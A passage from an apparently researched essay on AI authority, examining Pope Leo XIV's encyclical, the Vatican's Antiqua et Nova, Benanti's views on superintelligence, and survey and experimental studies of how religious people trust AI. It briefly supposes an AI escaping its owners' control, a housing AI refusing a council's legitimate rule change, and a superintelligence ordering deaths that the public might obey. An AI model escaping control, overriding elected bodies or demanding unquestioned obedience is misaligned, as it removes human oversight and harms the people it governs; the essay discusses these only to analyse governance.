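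Another difference is that Babel had a single plan, and the whole project stopped when that plan failed. In Jerusalem, a family could see whether its own stretch of wall was sound. One can infer from this comparison that an AI that ran every country's schools and courts would resemble Babel, even if every voter had approved it.

### What it means to disarm AI

In paragraph 110, Leo calls for people to "disarm" AI. He is partly thinking of weapons, and wants humans to remain responsible for lethal action, with records showing how they reached each decision. But he also describes "armed" competition as "an economic and cognitive phenomenon". In this sense, a company that cuts short its safety tests because a rival is about to release a new model is taking part in an arms race. A commentary published by the Social Science Research Council interprets the passage as a call to give up "the mentality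 of domination".

Leo writes that disarming AI "does not mean renouncing technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity". He thinks regulation alone is not enough, because AI must also be "welcoming and accessible". A safety law could make a model harmless but leave one company in control of it.

Leo says less about how to disarm. A company that tests its models for an extra six months may lose customers to one that doesn't, so it can't easily disarm alone. He therefore calls for shared rules, including international ones, and defends "a slower pace" in adopting AI as a form of responsible care.

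### Rule by AI and rule by its owners

"Preventing it from dominating humanity" could mean preventing AI from making the final decisions itself. It could also mean preventing the few people who own AI from using it to control everyone else, a danger Leo discusses at far greater length.

Leo XIV writes that AI "tends to amplify the power of those who already possess economic resources". He warns that small groups can use it to shape what people read and buy and to influence elections, and that such concentrated power tends to escape public oversight. He calls health and genetic data "the new rare earths of power", and wants people to decide who uses their data and for whose benefit. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) still finds him mild compared with earlier popes. Leo XIII attacked a "small number of very rich men" in 1891, and Pius XI attacked a "despotic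 economic dictatorship" in 1931.

The encyclical gives much less attention to rule by AI itself. Leo warns that people who hand their decisions to machines may lose some of their judgment, and he holds that only human beings should decide whether to kill. But he mostly treats AI as something people use on one another. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) criticizes him for never discussing artificial general intelligence, an AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, or the catastrophes leading scientists fear from it. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, calls the silence about a misaligned superintelligence "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document.

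I think these critics are right that the gap is serious. Taxes, audits and data rights all work by changing what the owners do. If an AI escaped its owners' control, most of Leo's remedies would stop working.

A remedy for one of these dangers can make the other worse. Suppose an AI allocates a city's public housing, and its owner tells it to move his friends to the top of the list. If engineers built the AI to obey its owner, the friends get the flats. If they built it to refuse any change to its rules, the owner can't cheat, but the AI may also refuse when the city council votes to give priority to families with children. Public ownership would not solve this if the AI could still overrule the council.

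Leo's best argument against the owners is that improving an AI's morals does not solve the problem "if that morality is determined by a few". Religion News Service takes this as a reference to companies such as Anthropic, which gives its models a written constitution. Like Estlund, Leo is asking who has the standing to decide. Even if a company chose excellent values for its AI, nobody gave it the job of choosing them for everyone. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave another reason for outside control at the encyclical's launch when he said that AI companies work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing.

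The Oxford philosopher Harcourt, in *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, doubts that a code based on wide agreement would be much better, since people can agree on something bad or trivial. He is more hopeful about spreading AI among many developers, so that no group can silence the others. Leo could accept much of this, because it would also stop a few people from deciding everything. But some common rules would still be needed. For example, if ten companies sold AI systems to landlords, tenants would need a law that covered all ten.

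### Why a person must answer for the decision

Two Vatican departments had prepared much of the ground sixteen months earlier, in the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025). This note, unlike the encyclical, discusses artificial general intelligence and superintelligence (paragraph 9) and the danger that people will lose control of AI (paragraph 45). It also contains an argument for keeping decisions with human beings:

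1. Someone must be accountable for decisions that people make with AI (paragraph 44).
2. Only a moral agent, who acts freely and accepts the consequences, can be accountable in the full sense (paragraph 39).
3. Human beings are moral agents and machines are not (paragraph 39).
4. Therefore ultimate responsibility must rest with human beings (paragraph 44).

Paragraph 46 adds that people who follow an AI's results are responsible for the power they have delegated. Leo similarly wants clear responsibility "at every stage", from the designers of a system to the people who rely on it.

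This argument shows that a person must answer for each decision, but someone can answer for a decision without making it. A railway's managers, for example, are responsible for its automatic signals, though none of them changes the lights by hand. The Vatican needs a further argument to show that a person must make a particular decision themselves.

Paragraph 94 warns against letting algorithms exclude mercy and "the hope that people are able to change". Suppose a parole system finds that 70% of prisoners with a certain record commit another crime. A parole board may be no better at telling which prisoners belong to the other 30%. But somebody has to decide how much risk the public should bear to give a prisoner a second chance, and the 70% figure does not settle that. An AI could apply the board's limit on risk to each case, but if it also set the limit, it would be making the decision that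 the Vatican wants to keep for people.

### Dignity and the common good

Leo holds that a person's dignity does not depend on ability, wealth, position or even good behaviour. This limits what any ruler may do. An AI government that scored its citizens by their usefulness and stopped medical care for the lowest tenth would violate their dignity, even if the scores were accurate and the money saved made everyone else healthier.

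In paragraph 55, the Vatican quotes a definition of the common good as the set of social conditions that help people reach fulfilment, "either as groups or as individuals". A ruler cannot promote the common good by ruining one town to enrich ten others, because it is not a sum of people's welfare. According to paragraph 54, nobody may violate human dignity or the common good for the sake of efficiency.

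The principles of human dignity and the common good do not determine who should rule. A newborn baby and a man with advanced dementia have full dignity, but neither governs anyone. An AI that respected everyone's dignity and served the common good would satisfy both principles. The Church needs the argument about moral agents or the principle of subsidiarity to exclude such an AI from power.

### What a town can do for itself

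Subsidiarity is the principle that a higher body should not take over what a lower one can do for itself. Pius XI gave the classic statement of it in the 1931 encyclical in which he attacked economic dictatorship. In paragraph 42 of its note, the Vatican applies the principle to AI, saying that every level of society shares responsibility for managing the technology. A later passage includes individual users and families among those who should respond to AI's effects.

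Under Pius's test for subsidiarity, a smaller body keeps the tasks it can do, even if a larger one would do them better. Rost thought subsidiarity would fail with a superintelligence, because the AI would do almost everything better and its job would keep growing. But doing a task better is not enough reason to take it over under Pius's test. Suppose people in a town wait 12 minutes for a bus on average, and would wait 9 if a national AI planned the routes. The town can run its buses, so it keeps them. If it cannot predict when its river will flood, the national system should provide forecasts and, where possible, leave the town to plan its own evacuation.

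It is hard to decide when a town counts as able. If every neighbouring town used the AI and cut its waits to 2 minutes, a wait of 12 minutes might start to look like failure. An AI could then gain one task after another without force, by changing what people expect.

Subsidiarity also gives Leo a reason to want international rules. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, so no single country can curb an arms race. The same principle would forbid an international body to do more than curbing the race requires. This partly answers Thiel's fear of a world state, although it does not provide a court that could stop such a body from overreaching.

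### Benanti on superintelligence

Benanti, a Franciscan friar, moral philosopher and Vatican adviser, had already written about rule by AI much more directly in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*. He warns that people may inadvertently create "a new, lifeless authority". He says AI must remain a tool and never become a master, and calls it "morally unacceptable" to build uncontrollable systems or to over-delegate critical decisions to them.

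"Over-delegating" implies that some delegation is acceptable, but Benanti rules out delegating decisions to take a life or deprive a person of liberty, whether on a battlefield, in a court or in a hospital. He also wants binding treaties with independent oversight, and a right to live free of AI.

Benanti would accept the development of superintelligence only with a broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and control it, and with clear public consent. Consent to building the machine would not give it authority to rule. If a nation voted to obey an AI for ever, Hobbes might recognise the AI as sovereign, but Benanti would still object. Paragraph 46 of *Antiqua et Nova* suggests why: the voters would remain responsible for the power they had handed over, so they would need some way to take it back.

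Benanti's word "lifeless" recalls an old argument against idols. In paragraph 106, reproduced in Inside the Vatican's *Letter #20, 2025, Monday, February 3* (2025), the Vatican warns people never to give AI "undue worth" and quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man who makes an idol is better than the idol because he has life and it does not. This argument counts against the view that AI "displaces God", which Kaebnick attributes to the founder of AGI House. It gives people less reason to distrust an AI's judgment, since a thermometer is also lifeless and measures a fever better than a nurse's hand.

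A reader who commented on Benanti's essay made the related point that even if people have souls and AIs do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do, so nobody can infer from the difference what AIs will never be able to do. This does not weaken Benanti's case for control, because a machine without a soul could still be dangerous.

Benanti's view of rights is harder to defend. He says that only those capable of duties and moral reflection should have rights. Taken literally, this would exclude newborns, while the Vatican insists in paragraph 34 that unborn children and unconscious people keep their full dignity. He would do better to base human rights on dignity, as the Vatican does, and argue separately that AIs lack it.

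### The argument without the image of God

The Vatican bases human dignity on the belief that God created people in his image. Only some steps in the argument about AI need that belief:

| Step | Does it need the image of God? | What a secular reader could say |
|---|---|---|
| Every person has dignity, whatever her abilities | For Leo, yes | People already treat one another as special |
| No machine can ever be a moral agent | Probably | Present AIs cannot pay compensation or serve a sentence |
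| Someone must answer for each decision | No | People whom a decision harms need an explanation and a remedy |
| A few owners should not control AI | No | Unchecked power invites abuse |
| Lower bodies should keep what they can do | No | They know local needs, and they lose skills they do not use |

Harcourt agrees with Leo about the special dignity of human beings but thinks it needs no theology. Following the philosopher Cora Diamond, he points out that people give each other names instead of numbers, treat the dead with solemnity, and do not think of them as food, even though eating a corpse would not require killing anyone. He contrasts this with a robot that has stopped working, which is just rubbish. Harcourt thinks these responses are part of human biology, and that religions and ethical theories are different attempts to make sense of them.

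This gives a secular reader a good reason to value people who cannot reason or work. But it is a less firm foundation than Leo's, because people have often failed to respond this way to slaves and foreigners, and they might begin to respond this way to machines. If millions of people named their chatbots and mourned them when a company shut them down, Harcourt would have to explain why those responses were mistaken, while Leo could say that God's image does not depend on how anyone feels.

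The claim about moral agency is harder to defend without religion. Leo rejects personhood for AI largely because an AI has no body and does not grow inwardly through experience. A secular reader may accept this about present systems but would still ask why a machine that understood moral reasons, acted on them and changed its conduct after criticism would need a body to count as a moral agent. UnHerd says the encyclical treats human intelligence too briefly to affect the debate about AI consciousness, and Haggstrom finds Leo's reasoning oversimplified despite its emphasis on dignity.

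### The Church's own authority

Leo warns that power in the hands of a few "tends to become opaque and evade public oversight". A critic could turn this argument against the Church. Popes choose the cardinals who elect their successors, and other Catholics have no vote. Under canon law nobody may judge the pope, and Catholics believe that his authority comes from Christ.

The Catholic Church teaches that all legitimate authority comes from God, and it expects rulers to use that authority for the common good. Since it does not treat consent as the ultimate source of authority, Leo is not contradicting himself by ruling without it. Most Catholics can also leave the Church without losing their bank accounts or doctors, while people who tried to leave the rule of an AI that ran the banks and hospitals might lose theirs.

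Accountability is the harder part of the charge to answer. A pope expects to answer to God, as a mufti does, but other people cannot see that happen. In the encyclical, Leo asks pardon for the Church's record on slavery, which it did not fully condemn until the nineteenth century. An institution that believed it had God's guidance took centuries to correct a terrible mistake. That is a reason to want outside checks on popes, and it also supports what Leo says about AI companies.

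### When refusing an AI could cost lives

The Vatican says in paragraph 74 of *Antiqua et Nova* that decisions about treating patients "should never be delegated to AI". An obvious objection, inferred from the rule, is that some patients would die as a result. Suppose that 100 people in a remote district catch a dangerous infection. The only doctor can reach 40 of them, and she treats 38 correctly. An AI working alone would treat 90 correctly. If the AI may not decide, 52 fewer people are treated correctly.

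The Vatican's warning against putting efficiency before dignity would not persuade a patient who wanted an antibiotic and could not see a doctor. The Vatican itself hopes, in paragraph 72, that AI will bring good care to isolated people.

A nurse could solve much of the problem by making the decision with the AI's advice. She would be accountable for it, and she could reject the advice if, for example, a patient mentioned an allergy the AI did not know about. Her presence would also help with the Vatican's other worry, in paragraph 73, that machines will make sick people lonelier.

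An insulin pump is a harder case because the software in some pumps adjusts a patient's dose every few minutes, even while she sleeps, and no nurse could approve every change. Taken literally, paragraph 74 would forbid a pump that used AI to adjust doses. A more sensible reading is that the patient and her doctor made the decision when they chose the pump and set its limits.

But a health minister could use the same reasoning to put an AI in charge of every hospital in the country and say that he made all its decisions when he signed the contract. The patient can take off her pump, and her doctor can check its record and change its settings at the next appointment. The minister's comparison would be fair only if patients could refuse the AI's treatment and doctors could correct it as easily.

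## How religious people judge AI authority

Popes, rabbis and muftis have told believers how far they may rely on AI, and psychologists and pollsters have begun to ask believers what they think. One finding was that thinking about God makes people more willing to accept an AI's recommendations, but other researchers repeated most of the experiments and did not find this effect.

### The experiments on thinking about God

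*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making* (Karataş and Cutright, 2023) reports eight experiments with 2,462 participants, comparing people who were led to think about God with people who were not. Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI* describes some of the methods. In one experiment, half the participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, patients in a dental clinic's waiting room heard either music that evoked God or secular music. The researchers also looked at whether being near a place of worship affected people's choices.

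They then measured how willing people were to take recommendations from an AI or from another person, on matters such as films, food, mutual funds and dental treatment. People who were thinking about God relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider the AI's.

Karataş and Cutright explain this finding by suggesting that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. Two of the experiments tested this explanation. In another, they found no support for the rival idea that people accept AI because it seems mysterious in the way God does.

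If the explanation is right, the AI gains only because people lose confidence in one another, which would give it little claim to authority. People built the AI, so anyone who has just remembered how fallible people are has a reason to doubt the AI too.

Even in the original results, thinking about God weakened people's usual preference for human advice but did not make them prefer AI. Cutright said the choice became "probably closer to 50/50 in many situations". She suggested that companies could make customers more open to AI with "subtle reminders of the smallness of mankind".

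Karataş and Cutright also found support in data on 53,563 people in 21 countries who were asked about robo-advisors, programs that manage investments. A sample that large makes a fluke unlikely, but it cannot show that religion is the cause. Religious people might, for example, be more likely to live where human financial advisers are scarce.

### The failed replication

In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024) closely replicated the five original experiments that had taken place online and found no effect distinguishable from zero.

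*Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, gives correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of all participants chose the AI's recommendation, a correlation of 0.03 would mean that about 51.5% of the people who had thought about God chose it, compared with 48.5% of the others, a difference too small for a shop to notice.

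Moore and colleagues did not retest the robo-advisor data or the other three experiments, which include the one at the dental clinic and one of the two on feeling small, so that part of the original evidence still stands. They say they cannot tell why the effects failed to appear, and conclude only that the evidence is "less compelling than the original paper purported".

Karataş and Cutright (2024) suggest in *Reply to Moore et al* that the size of the effect may depend on how well participants follow the instructions and what they already think of AI. Both explanations are plausible, because someone who types three words about God just to get paid has hardly thought about him, and someone who already likes AI advice has little reluctance to lose. But the original claim was about people in general, so either explanation would narrow it considerably. Repeating the dental-clinic experiment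 would be especially useful, because hearing music in a waiting room is closer to everyday life than writing an essay for a researcher.

Whether or not the effect is real, these experiments are about recommendations, and a participant who disliked the AI's choice of film could watch a different one.

### Robot preachers

Research on robot preachers suggests that believers can also judge a machine more harshly than a person. Jackson, Yam and colleagues began their research for *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* at Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto. A robot called Mindar, which looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy, gives a 25-minute sermon there, while human priests preach in the building next door.

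The researchers surveyed 398 visitors as they left either building. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, then about eight dollars, and could donate any part of it to the temple. Of those who had heard a human priest, 80% gave something, compared with 68% of those who had heard the robot, Mindar. Visitors rated the human priest's credibility at 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the robot's at 3.12.

The researchers did not randomly assign visitors to a building, and about 62% of the priest's audience believed in God, compared with 39% of Mindar's. The gap in donations remained after the researchers controlled for this difference and for earlier gifts to the temple. They could not control for differences between the sermons that the priest and Mindar gave.

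A second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, dealt with both problems. The researchers randomly assigned days to a robot or a human preacher, and both gave the same sermon from the *Tao Te Ching*. The 239 visitors rated the robot 1.15 points lower than the human for credibility. Those who heard the robot donated about 27% less, according to the researchers' model, and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. The study's main weakness is that it lasted only two weeks, and because the researchers randomised days rather than visitors, a few unusual days could have affected the result.

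The third study took place online with 274 American Christians. According to Cosmos, Jackson wrote a sermon himself, then told some participants that a human preacher had written it and others that an AI had. Participants who were told an AI wrote the sermon found it less credible, and Medical Xpress (2023) reports that this was because they thought an AI was less able to think or feel like a human.

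Jackson and colleagues explain the results with a theory about how people decide whom to learn from. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe is much more convincing after eating one. In the same way, a celibate priest shows that he believes what he preaches by giving something up for it, which a robot cannot do because it has nothing to give up.

"Credibility" in these studies means something close to sincerity. One question was whether the preacher "believes the message of the sermon". Most people would say that no robot does, so the question almost guaranteed part of the gap between the robot's and the human's ratings. Errors in the text cannot explain the Singapore robot's lower rating, since the human preacher used the same words. The visitors seem to have agreed with the muftis that who is speaking matters, even when the content is correct.

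Sincerity matters less in other jobs than it does in preaching. A tax inspector doesn't have to like the tax code to apply it correctly, so people who would walk out on a robot preacher might accept an AI that checked their tax returns.

Two details from the studies could matter more for government, though applying them there is an inference. In Singapore, visitors who heard the robot also rated the temple 0.80 points lower. A court that handed its cases to an AI might similarly lose some of the public's respect, even if the AI decided them well. In Kyoto, hearing Mindar was associated with far fewer donations among visitors who thought highly of human preachers, but with no clear difference among those who did not. If courts are like temples, a trusted court would lose more support by using an AI than a distrusted one would.

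### Information, advice and command

People can rely on an AI in at least three ways, which are often confused in surveys. Suppose a Catholic with flu asks an AI about fasting on Good Friday. If she asks what the Church's rule is, she wants information. If she asks whether she should fast this year, she wants advice, which she may reject. If the AI tells her to fast and she believes that this alone makes it wrong to eat, she has granted it the authority to command.

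Two recent American studies cover parts of this range. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026) draws on online surveys of 1,514 adults in November 2025 and 442 Protestant pastors a month later. Barna worked with Gloo, which *A third of Christians trust spiritual advice from AI* (Blair, 2026) describes as a technology platform for the faith world, so Gloo has a commercial interest in Christians using technology. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, which usually represents the whole population better than an online quota sample.

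| What the survey asked about | Result | What people would be granting |
|---|---|---|
| Turning to AI for spiritual guidance or Bible questions in the past month (Barna) | About a third of practising Christians had | Information or advice |
| Trusting AI's advice on growing spiritually (Barna) | 48% of practising Christians and 12% of pastors would | Advice |
| Whether AI's spiritual advice is just as trustworthy as a pastor's (Barna) | 30% of adults and 34% of practising Christians agreed | Advice |
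| AI advising people about their faith in God (Kennedy and colleagues) | 73% of adults wanted it to play no role | Advice |
| AI making decisions about how to govern the country (Kennedy and colleagues) | 60% of adults wanted it to play no role | Possibly command |

Thirty percent of Americans rate an AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's, while 73% want AI to stay out of spiritual matters. Both results can be true because someone who distrusts pastors can consider an AI just as trustworthy without trusting either. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful may also still think that AI should not advise people in general about God.

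Many practising Christians also worry about the AI advice they say they would trust. In Barna's survey, 83% were concerned that AI would misinterpret scripture, and 72% that it would replace pastors or other spiritual leaders. Since 48% would trust AI with their spiritual growth, at least 31% must trust it in this way while worrying that it would misinterpret scripture. They may be willing to use AI regularly without believing everything it tells them.

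Churchgoers are more evenly divided when a human stays in charge. In a September 2025 Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 American Protestant churchgoers, reported by Christianity Daily, 44% approved of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% opposed it. The pastor still delivers the sermon and is accountable for it, and the muftis likewise want human scholars to be accountable when they use AI.

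### Believers and everyone else

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 695 Americans in two studies in March and September 2025. Participants rated how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). People who prayed and attended services more often also sought this advice more often. The correlations were 0.31 and 0.33, so religious practice accounted for about a tenth of the variation in how often people asked.

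Much of the link seems to come from a general habit of seeking moral advice. Religious participants also asked for it more often from sources that had nothing to do with AI or religion. This habit accounted for about 72% of the link in the first study and 45% in the second. Zheng and colleagues conclude that religious people consult AI in addition to their other advisers rather than in place of them.

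The belief that chatbots are "trusted authorities" on morality accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the link in each study. A "trusted authority" in this sense is only an expert worth consulting. The evidence that religious people hold this belief more often is less consistent. In the first study, the researchers asked whether chatbots were trusted authorities for giving "accurate" moral advice, and more religious participants were more likely to agree. In the second, they left out the word "accurate". The difference between more and less religious participants was then smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for age, education, income, social status and politics. This may be due to the change in wording or to chance.

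Other surveys find a similar pattern. Blair reports that practising Christians were more likely than non-practising Christians and non-Christians to rate AI's spiritual advice as highly as a pastor's. *How sociodemographic factors relate to trust in artificial intelligence among students* links higher religiosity with more trust in AI among students in Poland and the United Kingdom.

One possible explanation, which has little to do with faith, is that religious people use AI more often in general. Barna found that 44% of practising Christians use AI often or very often in their personal lives, compared with 31% of all American adults. People who ask a chatbot about recipes and tax forms every day are likely to ask it about forgiveness eventually. Zheng and colleagues did not control for how often people used AI for other things, so their results do not rule out this explanation.

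*God or the Machine?* (2026), by contrast, found that more religious people were more anxious about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 Chileans. In a second sample, of 411 religious Americans, the more religious were more likely to see AI as a threat. The study suggests that part of the reason may be an aversion to "playing God", the feeling that people should not interfere with nature.

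The two sets of findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because Zheng and colleagues asked what people do, while the Chilean survey asked how they feel. Someone can dread what AI will do to the Church and still ask it how to apologise to her brother. Barna found a similar pattern among practising Christians. The surveys still conflict on whether religious people think better of AI in general, and the answer may depend on the country or on which feature of AI the question brings to mind.

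AI may also make people less religious. *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* describes an experiment in which 1,400 people read about advances either in AI or in other sciences. Those who read about AI reported weaker religious conviction. If using AI permanently weakened some people's faith, someone who stopped praying after starting to use chatbots would appear in a survey as a non-religious AI user. The surveys would then understate how many AI users had started out religious.

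### Comparing religious traditions

Most of the evidence is about American Christians. Among the Protestants in Lifeway's survey, 67% of those with evangelical beliefs were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, compared with 55% of those without. Evangelicals place great weight on the Bible, so they may have more to fear from a machine that misreads it, but the survey figures do not show that this explains the difference.

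Zheng and colleagues' two samples included 400 self-identified Christians but only eight Jews and eight Muslims. Eight people are too few to show whether Muslims are more or less willing than Christians to ask an AI for moral advice. This gap is serious because halakha and Islamic law both have well-developed rules about who may answer a religious question. A Muslim who thinks a fatwa needs a mufti might still ask a chatbot where to find one, and a survey with questions only about "spiritual advice" would not distinguish that from asking the chatbot for a ruling.

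The robot preacher studies cover three traditions, and people in all three found the machine less credible than a human preacher. The gap was 0.39 points among visitors in the Buddhist study in Kyoto and 1.15 in the Taoist study in Singapore. These gaps are not a reliable comparison of Buddhist and Taoist attitudes, because visitors in Kyoto rated both preachers, while each visitor in Singapore rated only the one they had heard. Many Japanese temple visitors also do not belong to a single religion.

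Views of AI may differ more between clergy and their congregations than between religious traditions. In Barna's survey, 12% of pastors would trust AI with spiritual growth, a quarter of the share among practising Christians. Pastors could be more cautious because they know more about how scripture can be misread, and because they have jobs to protect.

### AI in government

Kennedy and colleagues asked about several public tasks, and support was lower for tasks that came closer to ruling:

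- 70% of adults wanted AI to have at least a small role in searching for fraud in claims for government benefits.
- 61% wanted it to help identify suspects in a crime.
- 33% wanted it to help select juries.
- 27% wanted it to have a role in deciding how to govern the country, and only 4% wanted that role to be a big one.

When an AI flags a suspicious benefits claim, an official can check the claim before anyone loses money, and the official makes the decision. People seem much less willing to let an AI take part in that decision than to let it supply information.

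Even the question about governing is not clearly about command. A respondent who ticked "a small role" could have been thinking of a finance ministry using an AI to forecast tax revenue or a parliament letting one write the laws. The figures also describe the whole American public, so they do not show whether believers are more or less willing than atheists to let an AI govern.

### Whether people would treat a superintelligence as infallible

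In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) predicts that people might consider an artificial superintelligence as infallible as a god and stop questioning its decisions. He calls the result a "technocratic theocracy". He points out that nobody checks a calculator's multiplication, even if the calculator is unbranded and cost a dollar. He thinks a superintelligence could earn the same trust in almost everything.

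Uyar imagines an AI that has ended a world war and prevented a dozen others. One day it announces the names of 100 people who must die for the good of future generations. He asks whether the public, which no longer questions the AI's ethics, would go along with it. He admits that reactions could vary widely.

Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested something close to the first part of this prediction in pilot studies in the United Kingdom. In one, 362 people read about an imaginary system called OmegaAI that was comparable to ChatGPT. Some of them then read that a breakthrough had made it "super intelligent". Their average rating of its morality rose only from 3.22 to 3.46 out of 7. They still rated it less moral than a human, at −0.77 on a scale where 0 meant equally moral and −3 meant much less moral.

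In another of the studies, people who read that AI would soon overtake human intelligence trusted it a little more than people who read that it never would, but they also thought it more dangerous. They seem to have understood that a powerful mind is not necessarily good, which is the point Dung makes with the AI that cares only about revenue.

A third study gives Uyar more support. Participants read either that experts had found OmegaAI useless at vaccine research or that it had identified a promising vaccine in minutes. Trust averaged 3.10 out of 7 in the first group and 4.63 in the second, a gap nearly three times the one produced by a general forecast about AI's intelligence. A specific success seems to increase trust much more than such a forecast, and Uyar's superintelligence would have thousands of successes. But even the successful OmegaAI scored below an average human on morality.

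People also judge an AI's moral verdicts by their own values. Across three experiments, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* found that participants' reactions depended partly on whether the verdict matched their existing beliefs, independently of how much they liked AI in general. Many who disagreed with a verdict apparently concluded that the AI was wrong, whereas they would have changed their minds if they had thought it infallible.

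Uyar's comparison with religion also assumes that believers accept whatever they think God has decided. Some do, but Job and Rabbi Joshua both argued back. Someone who believes that only God is infallible has a religious reason to deny that a machine could be infallible. None of the studies tested whether believers apply that reason to AI, or showed that believers are especially likely to treat AI as a god.

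So the evidence does not support the prediction that people will believe a superintelligence is infallible. It is much less informative about whether they would act as if it were. A driver may know that her navigation app makes mistakes and still follow it every day because checking each turn is too much trouble. If an AI handled a country's pensions for 20 years, most people might obey it in the same way. Zheng and colleagues add that an AI can change people's views without their knowingly following its advice. They cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted people's views on social issues by suggesting how to finish their sentences.

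All of this evidence is also limited because the participants judged either present systems or a paragraph about an imaginary one, and nobody has lived under a superintelligence long enough to become used to it.

### The question almost nobody has asked

Almost no study covers an AI with the power to rule. Karataş and Cutright studied recommendations, Jackson et al. studied sermons, and both Barna and Zheng et al. asked about advice. Pew's question about governing comes closest, but it doesn't specify whether the AI's decisions would be binding.

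A study of authority could use a less dramatic example than a list of people to kill, such as an order during a drought for every household to stop watering its garden for a month. Researchers could tell one group of participants that the elected council gave the order, a second that it came from an AI the council had appointed, and a third that it came from an AI that had taken control of the water supply without anyone's agreement. The order and the reasons for it would be the same for every group.

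The researchers could then ask participants whether the order was sensible and whether they would obey it. Neither answer would show that they accepted the AI's authority, since a person might obey only because she agreed with the order or feared a fine. To test for acceptance, the researchers could also ask whether a woman who is sure the order is a mistake would be doing anything wrong if she watered her roses at night, when she would not be caught and nobody else needed the water.

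Believers and non-believers might agree on that question when the order came from the council but disagree when it came from the AI. If believers were more likely to say that she must obey even the AI that had seized control, Uyar would have better evidence for his theocracy. If they were less likely to say so, their religion might be protecting them from it. The researchers would need several hundred Muslims and Jews, not eight of each, to find out whether the answer differed between the two religions.
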